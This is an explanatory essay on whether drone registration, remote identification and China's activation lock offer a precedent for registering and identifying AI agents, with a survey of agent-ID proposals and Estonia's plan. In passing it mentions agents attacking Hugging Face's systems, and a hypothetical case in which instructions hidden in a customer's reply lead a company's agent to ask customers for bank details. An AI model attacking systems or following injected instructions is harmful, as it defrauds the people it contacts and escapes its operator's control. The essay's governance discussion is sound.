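# Drone regulation as a precedent for identifying and limiting AI agents

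## Why drones and AI agents are compared, and what a precedent must show

Drone regulation is the law governing aircraft with no pilot on board. Aviation authorities wrote most of the civilian rules in the 2010s and 2020s, after cheap drones had reached hobbyists, photographers and farmers. In most large countries, the rules now combine a register of drones and their owners, a signal that identifies a drone in flight, limits on where it may fly, and penalties for breaking the rules. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as browsing, buying, writing code or sending messages, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. Agents are newer than drones, and few laws deal with them specifically. Some officials and researchers now want similar registers, identifiers and limits for agents.

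### A machine whose sender nobody can see

Drones and AI agents both put distance between an act and the person behind it. Someone looking up at a drone sees the aircraft but not its pilot, who may be several streets away. In late 2024, New Jersey residents reported a wave of mysterious drones. According to EPIC, an American privacy organisation, some people speculated that foreign agents were responsible, while others suspected secret US government operations. EPIC calls the sightings "purported", which is fair because a witness who can't check which aircraft a light in the sky belongs to may not be able to tell a stranger's drone from an airliner.

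By 2019, American accident investigators had confirmed at least two collisions between drones and other aircraft, one with an Army helicopter near New York and one with a hot-air balloon in Idaho. Yet Fortune (2019) reported that police had found it all but impossible to catch people who flew drones illegally. Five days after that report, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, proposed that almost every drone should transmit identifying information to other aircraft and to people on the ground. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *FAA Seeks Comment on Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (Drones)* (2020) listed quick access to this data for police and safety officials among the benefits.

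People affected by AI agents have a similar complaint. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and someone facing a malfunctioning system may not know whom to contact to shut it down. In the summer of 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it took time to trace the attack to OpenAI. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) expect later attacks to be harder to attribute because malicious operators would hide their involvement, and they argue that people harmed by an untraceable agent have no recourse. Their only real example is the Hugging Face attack, which was eventually traced, so it is better evidence that attribution takes time than that it fails.

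### What an AI agent consists of, and who stands behind it

Suppose a woman in Leeds asks an AI agent to book her a weekend in Lisbon for under £400. The agent is built around an AI model, a very large file of numbers derived from training data, which takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot buy a ticket by itself. Other software, which developers call scaffolding, passes the request to the model, records what has happened so far, gets the next step from the model and carries it out using tools such as a web browser, a payment service or an airline's booking system. For most of these tools, the agent needs her login and card details, which a reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, considers a good reason to hesitate before using an agent.

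One running copy of the agent, called an instance, acts on her behalf that evening. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, tie an instance to a particular user, with its own interaction history, memory and set of tools, and liken it to the process number that an operating system gives each running program. The same model may be serving many other people at that moment. One instance might book a hotel in Lisbon while another, with different instructions or under an attacker's control, sends scam messages. A complaint about "the agent" could therefore refer to the model, the product or a single instance, and an investigator would need to look in a different place for each. An instance can also start further agents, such as one to compare hotels and another to watch fares. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, warned that stopping a harmful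 agent might require stopping these sub-agents too, and that no method existed for determining when an agent had created one.

The traveller is the operator because she sent the agent out and is responsible for what it does. The company that supplies the agent is the provider. Its closest counterpart is the drone manufacturer, but the likeness is loose because a manufacturer may have no further contact with a drone after selling it, whereas a provider usually keeps running the agent for its customers and can in principle see all its inputs and outputs. The airline sees only the requests that reach its own booking system.

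The provider may also be several companies. One may train the model, another may write the scaffolding and sell the product, and a third may rent out the computers it runs on. *Visibility into AI Agents* distinguishes between developers, deployers and compute providers. If the agent uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the company that made the model may have no further involvement.

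People are usually held responsible for what AI agents do. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* assigns responsibility to the humans and organisations that set an agent's objectives and grant its permissions. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* draws on the economics of principal-agent problems, which arise when one party acts for another who cannot fully monitor it. Both assume that an agent acts on behalf of some person or organisation.

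The Chinese vocabulary leaves this more open. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) sorts the Chinese terms into two groups. Some use *dàilǐ*, a proxy or representative, while others, such as *zhìnéngtǐ*, suggest an intelligent entity in its own right. China adopted an official definition in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), it lists the abilities of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. It doesn't mention a person for whom the system acts, so a regulator who wants to find the operator has to add that person to the definition.

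### Four questions that drone law answers

Registration ties a drone to a named owner in an official record. Even a complete record is of little use to a person who sees a drone over her house unless she can tell which drone it is. Regulators address this with Remote ID, the identity and position data that a drone broadcasts while flying. *Embodied AI* (2025) summarises American law as requiring drones to broadcast their identity, location and altitude, among other things. Remote ID also depends on registration, because a broadcast number can't be traced to an owner if the register doesn't link it to one.

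Authorities divide the air into zones, some open and some requiring permission. Many drones also carry geofences, which are boundaries set by coordinates that the drone's software warns about or refuses to cross. People who break the rules can face fines, confiscation, the loss of a licence and, in serious cases, prison. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025), a paper on drone security, gives a proposed drone regulator much the same jobs: registration, flight permission, real-time tracking and the enforcement of security rules.

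All four questions apply to the agent that books the trip to Lisbon. If an airline's fraud team notices five hundred odd reservations, it will first want to know whether one agent or many made them, and then who sent the agent or agents. It may also ask whether the operator had allowed that much spending, which is a question about limits, though these limits can't be drawn on a map. If the reservations turn out to be fraudulent, the team will need to know who has to pay for the losses.

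### How far the comparison has gone

In May 2026, The Economist compared the drone rules of China, which has millions of registered drones, with the country's planned register of AI agents. So far China has undertaken only to "explore" registration platforms, according to the policy translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The Economist also invoked the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government could easily change its course but does not know which harms will matter. By the time the harms are plain, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow, expensive and unpopular.

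American drone policy is an example of the late side of the dilemma. The FAA proposed Remote ID at the end of 2019, when drones were already common, and the rule became fully enforceable only in 2024. According to DroneLife, a trade news site, the rule met resistance from recreational pilots, privacy advocates and commercial users, some of whom feared that public location data would expose sensitive work. Governments may still be on the early side with AI agents, but perhaps not for long. Hadfield and colleagues cite a July 2026 report by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that more than half of internet traffic no longer comes from humans and that requests from AI agents had risen by over 1,700%.

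A precedent is attractive because it supplies some of the knowledge that governments lack. If drones and agents are alike in the relevant ways, a government can learn from ten years of drone rules what it would otherwise learn from accidents with agents. If they are not, it will adopt the wrong rules early and be too confident in them.

Few other writers have discussed drone law alongside software agents. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) used commercial drones as its worked example of a new way to regulate AI, in which drone makers, developers and users would have to buy the services of licensed private regulators. The danger in that example was an attack designed to fool a drone's AI, so the paper treated drones as products containing AI, not as a model for governing software. *Embodied AI* surveys American, European and British drone rules along with rules for virtual agents, but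 its subject is AI with a physical body.

Most people who design identifiers for agents have started from models other than drones. *IDs for AI Systems* mentions aircraft tail numbers, website certificates and the serial numbers on consumer goods. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* uses car licence plates, as do Hadfield and colleagues. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Werbach for tiers of registration modelled on corporate law, with legal protections for registered agents as an incentive to sign up. Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, organises a register of agents like the domain name system, the directory behind web addresses. That paper is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. Work on drone identification has also drawn on the internet. *Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP)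 Requirements and Terminology* (Card, Wiethuechter and colleagues, 2022), also written for the IETF, sets out how existing internet resources could make the identity that a drone broadcasts trustworthy.

There is no consensus on using drones as the precedent, so the case for them rests on a resemblance to AI agents that the other models lack. Like an agent, a drone acts away from its operator, costs little enough for amateurs to own, and can do harm before anybody knows whose it is. A car, by contrast, normally has its driver inside, and a company has a registered address. Drone law is also a whole set of tools already in use, so one can see how well a register works when the identification signal is poor, or how well a penalty works when the police cannot find the pilot.

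### What has to be true for a rule to carry over

When a mechanism in drone law works, it does so because certain facts about drones make it possible. Similarities between drones and AI agents justify copying the mechanism only if the corresponding facts hold for agents. Four conditions must be met: the thing to be identified can be singled out, someone can be compelled to build the mechanism in, breaches can be noticed, and a person whom authorities can reach bears the consequences. Each mechanism has to be checked separately, since registration might transfer even if geofencing does not. These are minimum conditions, and a rule that meets them could still cost too much or expose too much private information. If a rule has worked poorly for drones, that is a reason for caution about applying it to AI agents, even if it would transfer well.

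A drone is easy to single out because it is one object that can carry a serial number and remains the same drone over time. AI agents have no such natural unit. Hadfield and colleagues note that an agent can fork into separate versions, make identical copies of itself or merge with another agent, and they want identifiers that would work for agents lasting 20 milliseconds or 20 years. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues treat even a regenerated chat answer as a new instance. Engineers can work with that definition, but a public register based on it would fill up with entries for instances that no longer exist.

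A government can order drone manufacturers to build in a transmitter or a geofence, and it can ban the sale of drones without one. It can give similar orders to a provider that runs agents on its own servers. An operator who runs a downloaded open-weight model at home is much harder to reach this way, because no company runs the agent for them. Pressure can also come from the parties an operator deals with. HTTPS, the standard for secure web connections, spread without a central enforcer, largely because browser makers and other organisations pushed for it. Chan and colleagues suggest something similar for agents in financial services, where a service might admit agents that show no ID but limit the rate of their requests. It is unclear whether such pressure would sway an operator with something to hide.

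People can see or hear a drone in a forbidden place, or pick it up on radar, though not always reliably. But an agent that logs in with its operator's password may look to the airline exactly like the operator. Some harms would also not show up in any single transaction. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff for a company over a long period, with a bias that becomes apparent only when someone compares how many companies use such agents.

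Finally, the chain has to end at a person whom a court or regulator can reach. European law requires a remote pilot who takes responsibility for each flight, even when the drone can navigate by itself. Agents have no legal personality, so *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes "identity binding", which means verifying a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, without necessarily making the name public. An identifier alone is not enough. The register in Drake's draft allows for human operators but does not require them, so an agent could have a permanent, verifiable entry without being linked to anyone a regulator could fine.

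## Registering drones: the machine, the named owner and the activation lock

A drone register can record machines, owners or pilots. A machine has a serial code from its manufacturer, an owner has a name and an identity document, and a pilot may have a licence or a test certificate. If a drone comes down in a school playground, police can identify the machine from its serial code and contact the owner listed in the register. Neither record shows whether the owner, a nephew or a thief was flying it. A pilot's licence doesn't show this either, because it records what a person may fly, not which drone they flew on a given day.

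Most countries keep some records of both drones and their owners but differ in which they rely on. China registers every drone to a named owner and now uses a technical lock to stop unregistered drones from flying. The United States lets hobbyists put one registration number on all their drones. The European Union mostly registers operators rather than their drones.

### From a sticker to a condition of flight

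China began by registering drones to named owners. The *Regulations on Real-name Registration of Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), issued by the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), required anyone who owned a drone with a maximum take-off weight of 250 grams or more to register it from June 2017. Manufacturers entered their models in the online registration system, along with each buyer's name and mobile number. Owners used the same system to supply an identity document number, contact details, the drone's model and serial number, and the purpose of use. The system then emailed the owner a registration number, such as UAS00000003, and a QR code, which the owner had to print on a sticker at least two centimetres square and attach to the drone.

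An unregistered drone flew just as well as a registered one. Officials could in principle compare the manufacturers' lists of buyers with the list of owners, but the two would no longer match after a second-hand sale. Liang Feng, who heads a low-altitude technology institute at a college in Shandong, described the 2017 system as static, with unalterable entries and no follow-up, in an interview with Li and Yue (2025) for *管住无人机“任性飞”！两项新国标明年5月1日起实施*. His description is a little unfair, because the rules required owners to cancel an entry when they sold, scrapped or lost a drone, and required buyers to make a new one. But officials had no ready way of noticing when people didn't.

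China's State Council and Central Military Commission then issued national legislation, the *无人驾驶航空器飞行管理暂行条例* (2023), or Interim Regulations on drone flight, which came into force on 1 January 2024. Separate articles cover the product, its owner and its pilot. Article 9 requires manufacturers to give each drone a unique product code. Article 10 requires owners to register under their real names, and it drops the 250-gram minimum weight set in 2017. Whether a pilot needs a licence depends on which of the five size classes in Article 62 the drone belongs to.

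| Class | Weight | Main performance limits | Pilot's licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Under 0.25 kg empty | 50 m height, 40 km/h | No |
| Light | Up to 4 kg empty and 7 kg at take-off | 100 km/h | No |
| Small | Up to 15 kg empty and 25 kg at take-off | None on speed or height | Yes |
| Medium | Up to 150 kg at take-off | None on speed or height | Yes |
| Large | Over 150 kg at take-off | None on speed or height | Yes |

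The micro class limits height as well as weight, so a 249-gram drone that can climb to 500 metres doesn't qualify, and a manufacturer can't avoid the stricter rules just by making a drone lighter. A hobbyist with a two-kilogram camera drone must register as its owner but doesn't need a licence. He does have to pass a theory test before flying it in controlled airspace, where every flight needs prior approval. People who do routine farm work with agricultural drones of up to 150 kilograms need only a certificate from the manufacturer's training course. The authorities therefore have an owner's name for most hobby drones but no record of a pilot.

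The activation lock came from the Chinese Ministry of Transport's *民用无人驾驶航空器运行安全管理规则* (2024), a set of rules on operating drones safely. It requires manufacturers to ensure that any drone they produce after 1 January 2024 will activate only once its owner has registered. The register holds the owner's legal identity and contact details, data about the drone, and its intended use. DJI, the largest drone manufacturer, told app developers in its *China Compliance Sample* (2024) that an aircraft bought and activated after that date would not take off normally in mainland China until it had received its registration data.

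The activation lock is older than the national standard that now describes it. The ministry had already set the result manufacturers had to achieve. Cao (2025), in *民航局发布两项无人机强制性国家标准*, a report for the state broadcaster, explains that the standard adds common procedures, tests and data formats for participating systems.

### How the activation lock works

China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued the standard GB 46761-2025, *Registration and activation requirements for civil unmanned aircraft* (2025), which took effect on 1 May 2026. It defines activation as initialising a drone so that it can fly. A new drone must not be able to fly when it reaches the customer.

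Suppose a man in Chengdu buys a camera drone. He first registers it in the aviation authority's system. According to Sixth Tone's *China Mandates Registration, Real-Time Tracking for Civilian Drones* (2025), he has to submit his identity information, the product model and serial number, and the drone's intended use. He then starts activation on the drone's own equipment, which includes its remote controller. The drone sends a request to the manufacturer's server, which queries the government register. The register returns a status of "normal", "canceled" or "no record". If the status is "normal", the manufacturer's server activates the drone; otherwise, the drone stays on the ground.

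Manufacturers can also let the drone's equipment query the register directly, without going through their own server. Either way, the standard specifies a separate data link for reporting the activation status back to the register, as SAMR sets out in an annex. The government can therefore know which registered drones are able to fly, as well as who owns them.

This procedure verifies an entry in a database but can't verify who is holding the controller. The standard's definition of "owner" includes a person who registers the drone in his own name with the real owner's authorisation. For example, a company could have an employee register its drones, and the name on the record might then be neither the buyer's nor the pilot's. The lock would also open for someone who managed to register with a borrowed identity.

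The lock also depends on systems outside the drone, because it needs an internet connection at some point. DJI notes that the function that fetches a drone's registration status cannot go online in one of the company's restricted data modes.

Science and Technology Daily's *China Releases Mandatory Drone Standards* (2025) reports that a drone must be unable to fly after deactivation, as before activation. The transport ministry's rules require an owner to cancel the registration if ownership or the right of possession changes, or if the drone crashes or goes out of use. The buyer of a second-hand drone must register it in their own name before activating it. Liang, the researcher in Shandong, says the new standard lets users unbind a drone from one person and transfer it to another. An owner who has stopped using a drone can also cancel its activation to prevent misuse.

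Resale remains a weak point because it relies on the seller to cancel the registration. If he hands over an active drone without doing so, the buyer may be able to fly it under the seller's name. The seller has a good reason to cancel, since police who recover the drone after an accident will come to him first, but he may not think of that.

The activation lock may require a manufacturer to keep a server running after the sale so that a second or third owner can activate the drone. If the company closes, those owners could be unable to activate their drones unless the drones can query the register directly. The government can impose this duty because factory-made drones come from companies it can find. More than 150 Chinese manufacturers had complied with the companion standard on in-flight identification by July 2026, according to ICAO's *Civil Unmanned Aircraft System Operational Identification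 Progress in China* (2026), a paper that China presented to the UN's aviation agency.

### Product codes, toys and older drones

An owner's entry is only useful if it identifies the right machine. Another standard, GB 46860-2025, will give drones a uniform product code from 1 January 2027. According to SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, the code has 20 characters and consists of a manufacturer's code, a model number and a serial number. People who assemble their own drones use an individual identification code in place of the manufacturer's and model codes. This covers drones built from parts, which have no factory number to register.

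Different agencies keep the product codes and the owner register. *民用无人驾驶航空器生产管理若干规定*, a draft of rules for drone production, would require manufacturers to file their codes with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology before putting the drones on the market. If a repair changed a code, they would have seven working days to report it. The aviation authority keeps the owner register. Police who find a code on a wreck can trace the drone to a person only if the two sets of records match. To allow this, the Interim Regulations have the agencies share production, registration and usage data through one national platform.

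Toys and model aircraft are exempt from both standards, but GB 46761 defines them narrowly. A flying toy must weigh less than 250 grams and stay below 30 metres in height, 100 metres in range and 18 kilometres an hour. It must also be manually controlled throughout and have no camera. A model aircraft can weigh up to 25 kilograms, but it can't hold its height or position automatically. If something sold as a toy or model performs like an ordinary drone, the owner still has to register it. Police, customs and emergency service drones come under separate arrangements.

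Older drones are harder to bring into the system because many predate the idea of an activation lock. Caixin's *China to Require Real-Name Registration for All New Drones* (2025) reports that their owners have 12 months from the day the rule took effect, until spring 2027, to comply. For the new product code, drones already in use have 36 months, until the start of 2030. During these periods the authorities depend on owners coming forward, much as they did in 2017, unless manufacturers can add the lock through a software update.

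Beijing has gone further than any other Chinese city had. It banned the sale and rental of drones from 1 May 2026 and gave existing owners three months to register with the local police, according to Caixin's *Beijing to Impose Sweeping Drone Sales Ban From May 1* (2026). Because new drones are kept out of the city, officials have a roughly fixed number to count.

### Owners, operators and thresholds elsewhere

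In December 2015 the FAA began requiring American hobbyists to register drones weighing more than 250 grams. John Taylor, a model aircraft enthusiast, challenged the rule in court, citing a 2012 law that barred the FAA from making new rules about model aircraft. In May 2017 a federal appeals court held in *Taylor v. Huerta* that compulsory registration was such a rule, and hobbyists no longer had to register. Congress restored the requirement that December through a defence spending law, and in 2018 it repealed the 2012 ban.

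The case was about the FAA's legal authority, so it is not evidence that registration works badly. It does show the risk of rushing a rule. *Clarification of the Applicability of Aircraft Registration Requirements for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a comment sent to the FAA in late 2015 by the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, had warned that a court might overturn the rule on these grounds. It also objected that the government planned to have the register running by mid-December, which left no time for public comment.

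Under current US rules, commercial operators must register each drone, whatever it weighs. Recreational flyers must register only if they have a drone of 250 grams or more, and they can use the same number on all their drones. In *Defending Against Drones*, her testimony to the US Senate, Donohue (2025) put the FAA's total at more than one million registered drones, with about 421,000 commercial registrations and 383,000 recreational ones. Because one recreational number can cover several drones, these figures don't show how many drones hobbyists own. An investigator who recovers a crashed drone can still use the shared number to find its owner.

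The European Union uses the shared number more widely. Under its 2019 drone regulation, operators register once, in the country where they live or have their main place of business, and put the resulting number on every drone they fly. Only drones that need a certified design, such as those for carrying passengers, are registered individually. Operators must register if their drone weighs at least 250 grams, or if it is lighter but has a camera and doesn't count as a toy. A company can replace its whole fleet without registering again, as long as its own details stay the same.

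Britain issues an Operator ID to the person responsible for a drone and a Flyer ID to the person flying it. Since 1 January 2026, anyone flying a drone of 100 grams or more outdoors has needed a Flyer ID, which requires an online theory test. An Operator ID is required from 250 grams, or from 100 grams if the drone has a camera. Of the countries discussed here, Britain therefore keeps the fullest record of hobby pilots, but a Flyer ID doesn't show who was flying a drone on a particular day.

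Japan also set its threshold at 100 grams. MLIT's *無人航空機登録要領* (2021), the transport ministry's registration guidelines, covers drones of that weight or more, except those flown indoors and a few others. The ministry wants to know who owns a drone so that it can investigate accidents and make sure owners take necessary safety measures.

A weight threshold spares parents from registering a child's toy, but manufacturers can design around it. *America's Drone Future*, an opinion piece by two investors in The Cipher Brief, criticizes companies for deliberately making capable camera drones that weigh just under 250 grams. Weight makes some sense as a measure of how badly a falling drone could hurt someone, but it is a poor measure of how well a drone can film people inside their homes, which is presumably why the British and European rules also take the camera into account.

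### What registration has achieved

China's register grew 74.7% in 2024 to 2.213 million drones and reached 2.726 million by June 2025, according to BCCCI's *Civil drone standards to bolster industry*, a reprint of a China Daily article. By the end of 2025 it held 3.28 million. Most owners are private individuals. Sixth Tone counted more than 1.5 million individual registrations at the end of 2024.

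The lock, which manufacturers had to build in from the start of 2024, may have helped the register grow, but drone use was also booming. Flight hours in the first half of 2025 were 149% higher than a year earlier, so the register would have grown even if the share of owners who registered had stayed the same. GB 46761 can't explain any of these figures because it came into force later. Some of the entries may also be out of date, since a Chinese registration remains valid until someone cancels it, and a lost drone stays on the register if its owner never reports the loss.

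Compliance is hard to judge because there are few good figures on how many working drones are unregistered. The investors writing in The Cipher Brief suggest that unregistered drones in the United States may outnumber registered ones by three to five times. They don't explain how they got that ratio, and they have money in companies that sell defence technology. With about a million drones registered, the ratio would imply at least three million unregistered ones already, which is hard to reconcile with the FAA forecast they quote of nearly two million drones in American airspace within the next few years. Many of the unregistered drones could also be light recreational ones whose owners have no duty to register, so the ratio would be a poor measure of how many people break the law.

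The Mercatus Center doubted from the outset that a register could be worth its cost. People can build drones from basic parts, modify them until little of the original remains, buy them from foreign websites and resell them privately. Careful owners would register, but anyone planning to misuse a drone could easily avoid doing so. The centre pointed to Canada's firearms register, which officials estimated in 1995 would cost $119 million and which eventually cost between $629 million and $2 billion. It concluded that the government should register only the largest and most powerful drones.

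Part of this is now out of date. China's register of small drones has passed three million entries and still works well enough for manufacturers to query it at every activation, although the centre feared that such a register would grow too large to manage. Canada, which the centre praised for having no register of hobby drones, introduced one in 2019.

The argument about evasion is stronger, but it assumes that most people who cause trouble intend to. When the US government launched its register in 2015, Anthony Foxx, the transport secretary, defended it partly as a chance to teach new flyers the rules. Sixth Tone gives that defence some support, listing limited public awareness as one reason enforcement has struggled in China. Someone who flies near an airport out of ignorance has no reason to avoid registering, and officials can use the register to contact them before their first flight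 as well as after an accident.

China's lock goes further because it doesn't rely on owners choosing to register. To avoid registration, the owner of a new factory-made drone would have to defeat the lock, use someone else's identity or build his own machine, and each of these takes more effort than leaving a form blank. The lock does much less about the home-built drones that worried the Mercatus Center. GB 46860 provides a code for them, but the builder has to apply it, and a builder who wants to stay anonymous won't do so.

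Registration also doesn't stop a registered owner from breaking the rules. Sixth Tone reports that some Chinese users buy fake flight approvals online, and others alter their drones to fly faster or enter forbidden zones. Liang told Li and Yue that the authorities had long struggled to find out who was flying and where. He expects that to change only now that the standards link the owner's entry to the identity a drone transmits in flight.

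## Registering AI agents: what would the entry refer to?

A drone's serial code refers to the same object throughout its life, so governments only had to decide whose name to record with it. With AI agents, they would first have to decide what an entry refers to. It could be the operator, who puts the agents to work and is responsible for them, or the agent product, which is the particular software a provider supplies. It could also be a deployment, which is one product set up for a particular job with its own instructions, accounts and permissions, or an instance, which is a single running copy.

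The underlying AI model would be a poor thing for an entry to refer to because many unrelated products can run on the same model. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) accordingly treats registers of the most advanced models and registers of autonomous agents as separate projects.

### One company, four ways to count

A parcel company might use three agent products. One messages customers to rearrange missed deliveries, another disputes invoices with suppliers, and a third hires replacement vans. The company has set up each product separately in four countries, which makes twelve deployments. Together they run 50,000 sessions a day, and each session starts four helper agents, perhaps to check an address or compare prices. Every session and every helper is an instance, so the company creates 250,000 instances a day.

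| Registered unit | Entries for this company | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 1 | Who answers for the agents and how to reach them |
| Agent product | 3 | Which software acted, who supplied it and who else uses it |
| Deployment | 12 | The agent's job, its permissions and who approved them |
| Instance | 250,000 a day | Which running copy acted, when, and which agent started it |

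China's drone register held 3.28 million entries at the end of 2025. If the parcel company had to register every instance, its entries would exceed that total within two weeks.

Now suppose that 300 of its French customers receive messages asking for their bank details. An operator's entry would show the police which company to call and the customers whom to sue. But the police couldn't tell from it whether the fault lay in the software, the French set-up or a few sessions. A product entry would help them warn other companies that use the same software. A deployment entry might show that the French agent was not supposed to ask for bank details, which would suggest that somebody had tampered with it. The police would need records of individual instances to discover that an attacker had hidden instructions in one customer's reply, and that every bad message came from a session that had processed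 that reply.

The units are therefore partly complementary. An instance record helps with compensation only if it can be traced to an operator, and explaining an incident takes records of what each instance did as well as the operator's entry. The European Union's drone rules give a company one operator number for its whole fleet, but a drone's serial code can still distinguish it from the others. The parcel company's agents would have no equivalent of the serial code unless someone issued them identifiers.

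Size alone doesn't rule out a register of instances. A quarter of a million entries a day is about three a second, which a database could easily handle, although many companies would be adding entries at once. The register's contents would be a bigger problem. After a year, this company alone would have added more than 91 million entries, nearly all for instances that had stopped running. Where people use agents for their own affairs, the entries would also show when they had used them and perhaps for what. A register of instances would therefore be closer to a log of drone flights than to a drone register, which records who owns each drone, and a government would need a much better reason to hold it.

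### Identifiers for instances

*IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, is the best-developed proposal for identifying instances, and it does not require a central register. It assigns IDs to instances because two copies of the same product can behave differently. Each ID contains an identifier, which is a unique string that refers to one instance, and attributes. The attributes are any information that might matter to someone dealing with that instance, such as the name of the company running it, the results of safety tests or a link to earlier incidents.

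The attributes can describe something broader than the instance. An incident history, for example, could cover one instance, everything a particular user has run, or every instance of a certain version of ChatGPT. So an ID issued to a session could still give the parcel company's customers information about the product. It could also name the instance that created the session and any instances the session created. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to run an influence campaign, and the agent creates many others, each to influence a different person. If their IDs lead back to the original agent, an investigator can treat the messages as one campaign.

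They also explain why existing identifiers are not enough. An access token for a hotel's booking system identifies a user or a device, but an airline won't recognise it. A user account separates one person's activity from another's, but it doesn't distinguish between two agents sent out by the same person. An agent can include its product name in a request, but an attacker can copy the name.

Services and other agents could receive the IDs during an interaction, and auditors and regulators could obtain them later from records. Chan and colleagues would attach a user's identity only where the stakes are high, such as when a company uses AI to control critical infrastructure, and they suggest that perhaps only government authorities should see it. They admit that anyone who obtains the identity could pass it on. They leave open how long an ID should remain available after its instance has ended,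 though they note that banks must keep records for set periods.

An ID that looks valid may still be misleading. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one in a provider's name, or attach a genuine ID to their own instance. Digital signatures can deal with forgery, but a copied ID would pass any check against a list because it is genuine, and the police would then contact the wrong operator.

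Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, starting in areas where agents can have large effects, such as payments or contacting people. They set aside the case in which one company runs an AI system for a second company, which modifies it and supplies it to a third. This is a serious gap for any register, because each company could reasonably say that another should have made the entry.

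Linking an entry to a person raises a similar difficulty. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, notes that responsibility may fall partly on the employee who uses an agent, partly on the managers who review its work and partly on the company. An entry with room for one name would leave some of them out. The paper suggests that a trusted intermediary might hold the identities and release them only when needed. Some services already have a link to a person. A bank has to verify its customers, so by default it can attribute an agent's payments to the account holder. No comparable system covers agents dealing with other agents.

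### Borrowing from company law

Some lawyers would rather register something that a court can hold liable. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) predicts billions of agents that merge, split and dissolve, and raises the question of how a court could tell which one caused an injury. It cites the corporation as an earlier solution to a similar problem. Large businesses involved so many people that a victim could not easily identify who was responsible, so the law gave the business itself a registered name and assets, and let people sue it.

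Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, may apply the idea directly. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes the state's proposal for an "artificial intelligence company", a new legal form that would give an autonomous system a legal identity. A victim could then bring a claim against the company. But the company might have no money to pay, and an operator might set one up precisely to protect his own assets from claims. In that case, an investigator could use the register to identify the company, but the victim would still receive no compensation.

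Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, deals with this risk by asking some registrants for money in advance. His regime has three tiers:

- Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, which makes it visible to the legal system.
- Standard registration makes it a "legal-governance object" with defined attributes, and brings legal protections as a reward for signing up.
- Full registration requires a surety bond, which is a guarantee that money will be available if the registrant fails to pay, and a Ricardian contract for settling disputes. A Ricardian contract is a legal agreement that software can also process.

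*Law at the Speed of AI* includes among the standard tier's attributes the agent's function, the company responsible for deploying it, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy. These attributes describe a deployment better than they describe a product or an instance. The parcel company would probably need twelve entries, and would have to change one if it allowed its French agent to take payments.

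Werbach relies on insurance rather than a government order. He expects the register to supply the information insurers need, and insurance to make registration worthwhile. This could work for the parcel company, which has customers to reassure and assets to protect, but it offers little to a fraudster, who doesn't want insurance and won't post a bond. The Mercatus Center made much the same objection to drone registration. A voluntary register could still help by making unregistered agents look more suspicious, but only once most honest operators had joined.

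*Law at the Speed of AI*, by Blycha and colleagues, would instead require an entry for every agent that does anything of consequence. The entry would be tied to an identified legal person and to the documents that define the agent's authority. These documents might state what the agent may buy, for whom and up to what amount. An investigator would learn who was responsible and whether the agent had exceeded its instructions. The public part of the entry could be brief. Blycha and colleagues would leave the documents with the parties, keep names out of public view and have a body independent of AI companies run the register.

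The paper proposes registering an agent when its operator creates it, since a later entry can't show who authorised the agent's earlier acts. That rule is sensible for a deployment that lasts for months, but it is harder to apply when agents create other agents. For military systems, the paper would give each copy its own entry beneath the original's. If the parcel company had to do the same for its helpers, it would add 200,000 entries a day, which is almost the same as registering instances. The proposal would need a rule for deciding whether a helper is a new agent or part of the existing one. It is also untested, and the paper lists a formal threat model and empirical validation among its open questions.

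### Estonia's second number for a person

Estonia has moved from a plan to a bill in five months. *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (ERR News, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Kristen Michal approved an advisory council's proposal on 16 June to create a digital identity for AI agents. Estonia's 1.3 million residents use digital IDs to see a doctor, sign documents and marry. *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026) explains that an agent can't legally authenticate itself or sign anything in this system, so it has to use a person's credentials and gets access to everything that person can access.

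Michal wanted agents to have narrower powers. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that may only view data, prepare a document or draw up a payment, or may act only within a financial limit. The agent would act for a person or a company. At this stage the plan resembled a register of deployments, since each agent would have an identity and a set of permissions.

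The bill that followed is much more modest. The initial draft would have let both people and companies register agents, and a person could have had several. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which relays a report by the public broadcaster, says only individuals will be able to register at first, with one agent each. The government will assess the results before deciding what to do next. Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, also said the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but would not give agents identities of their own.

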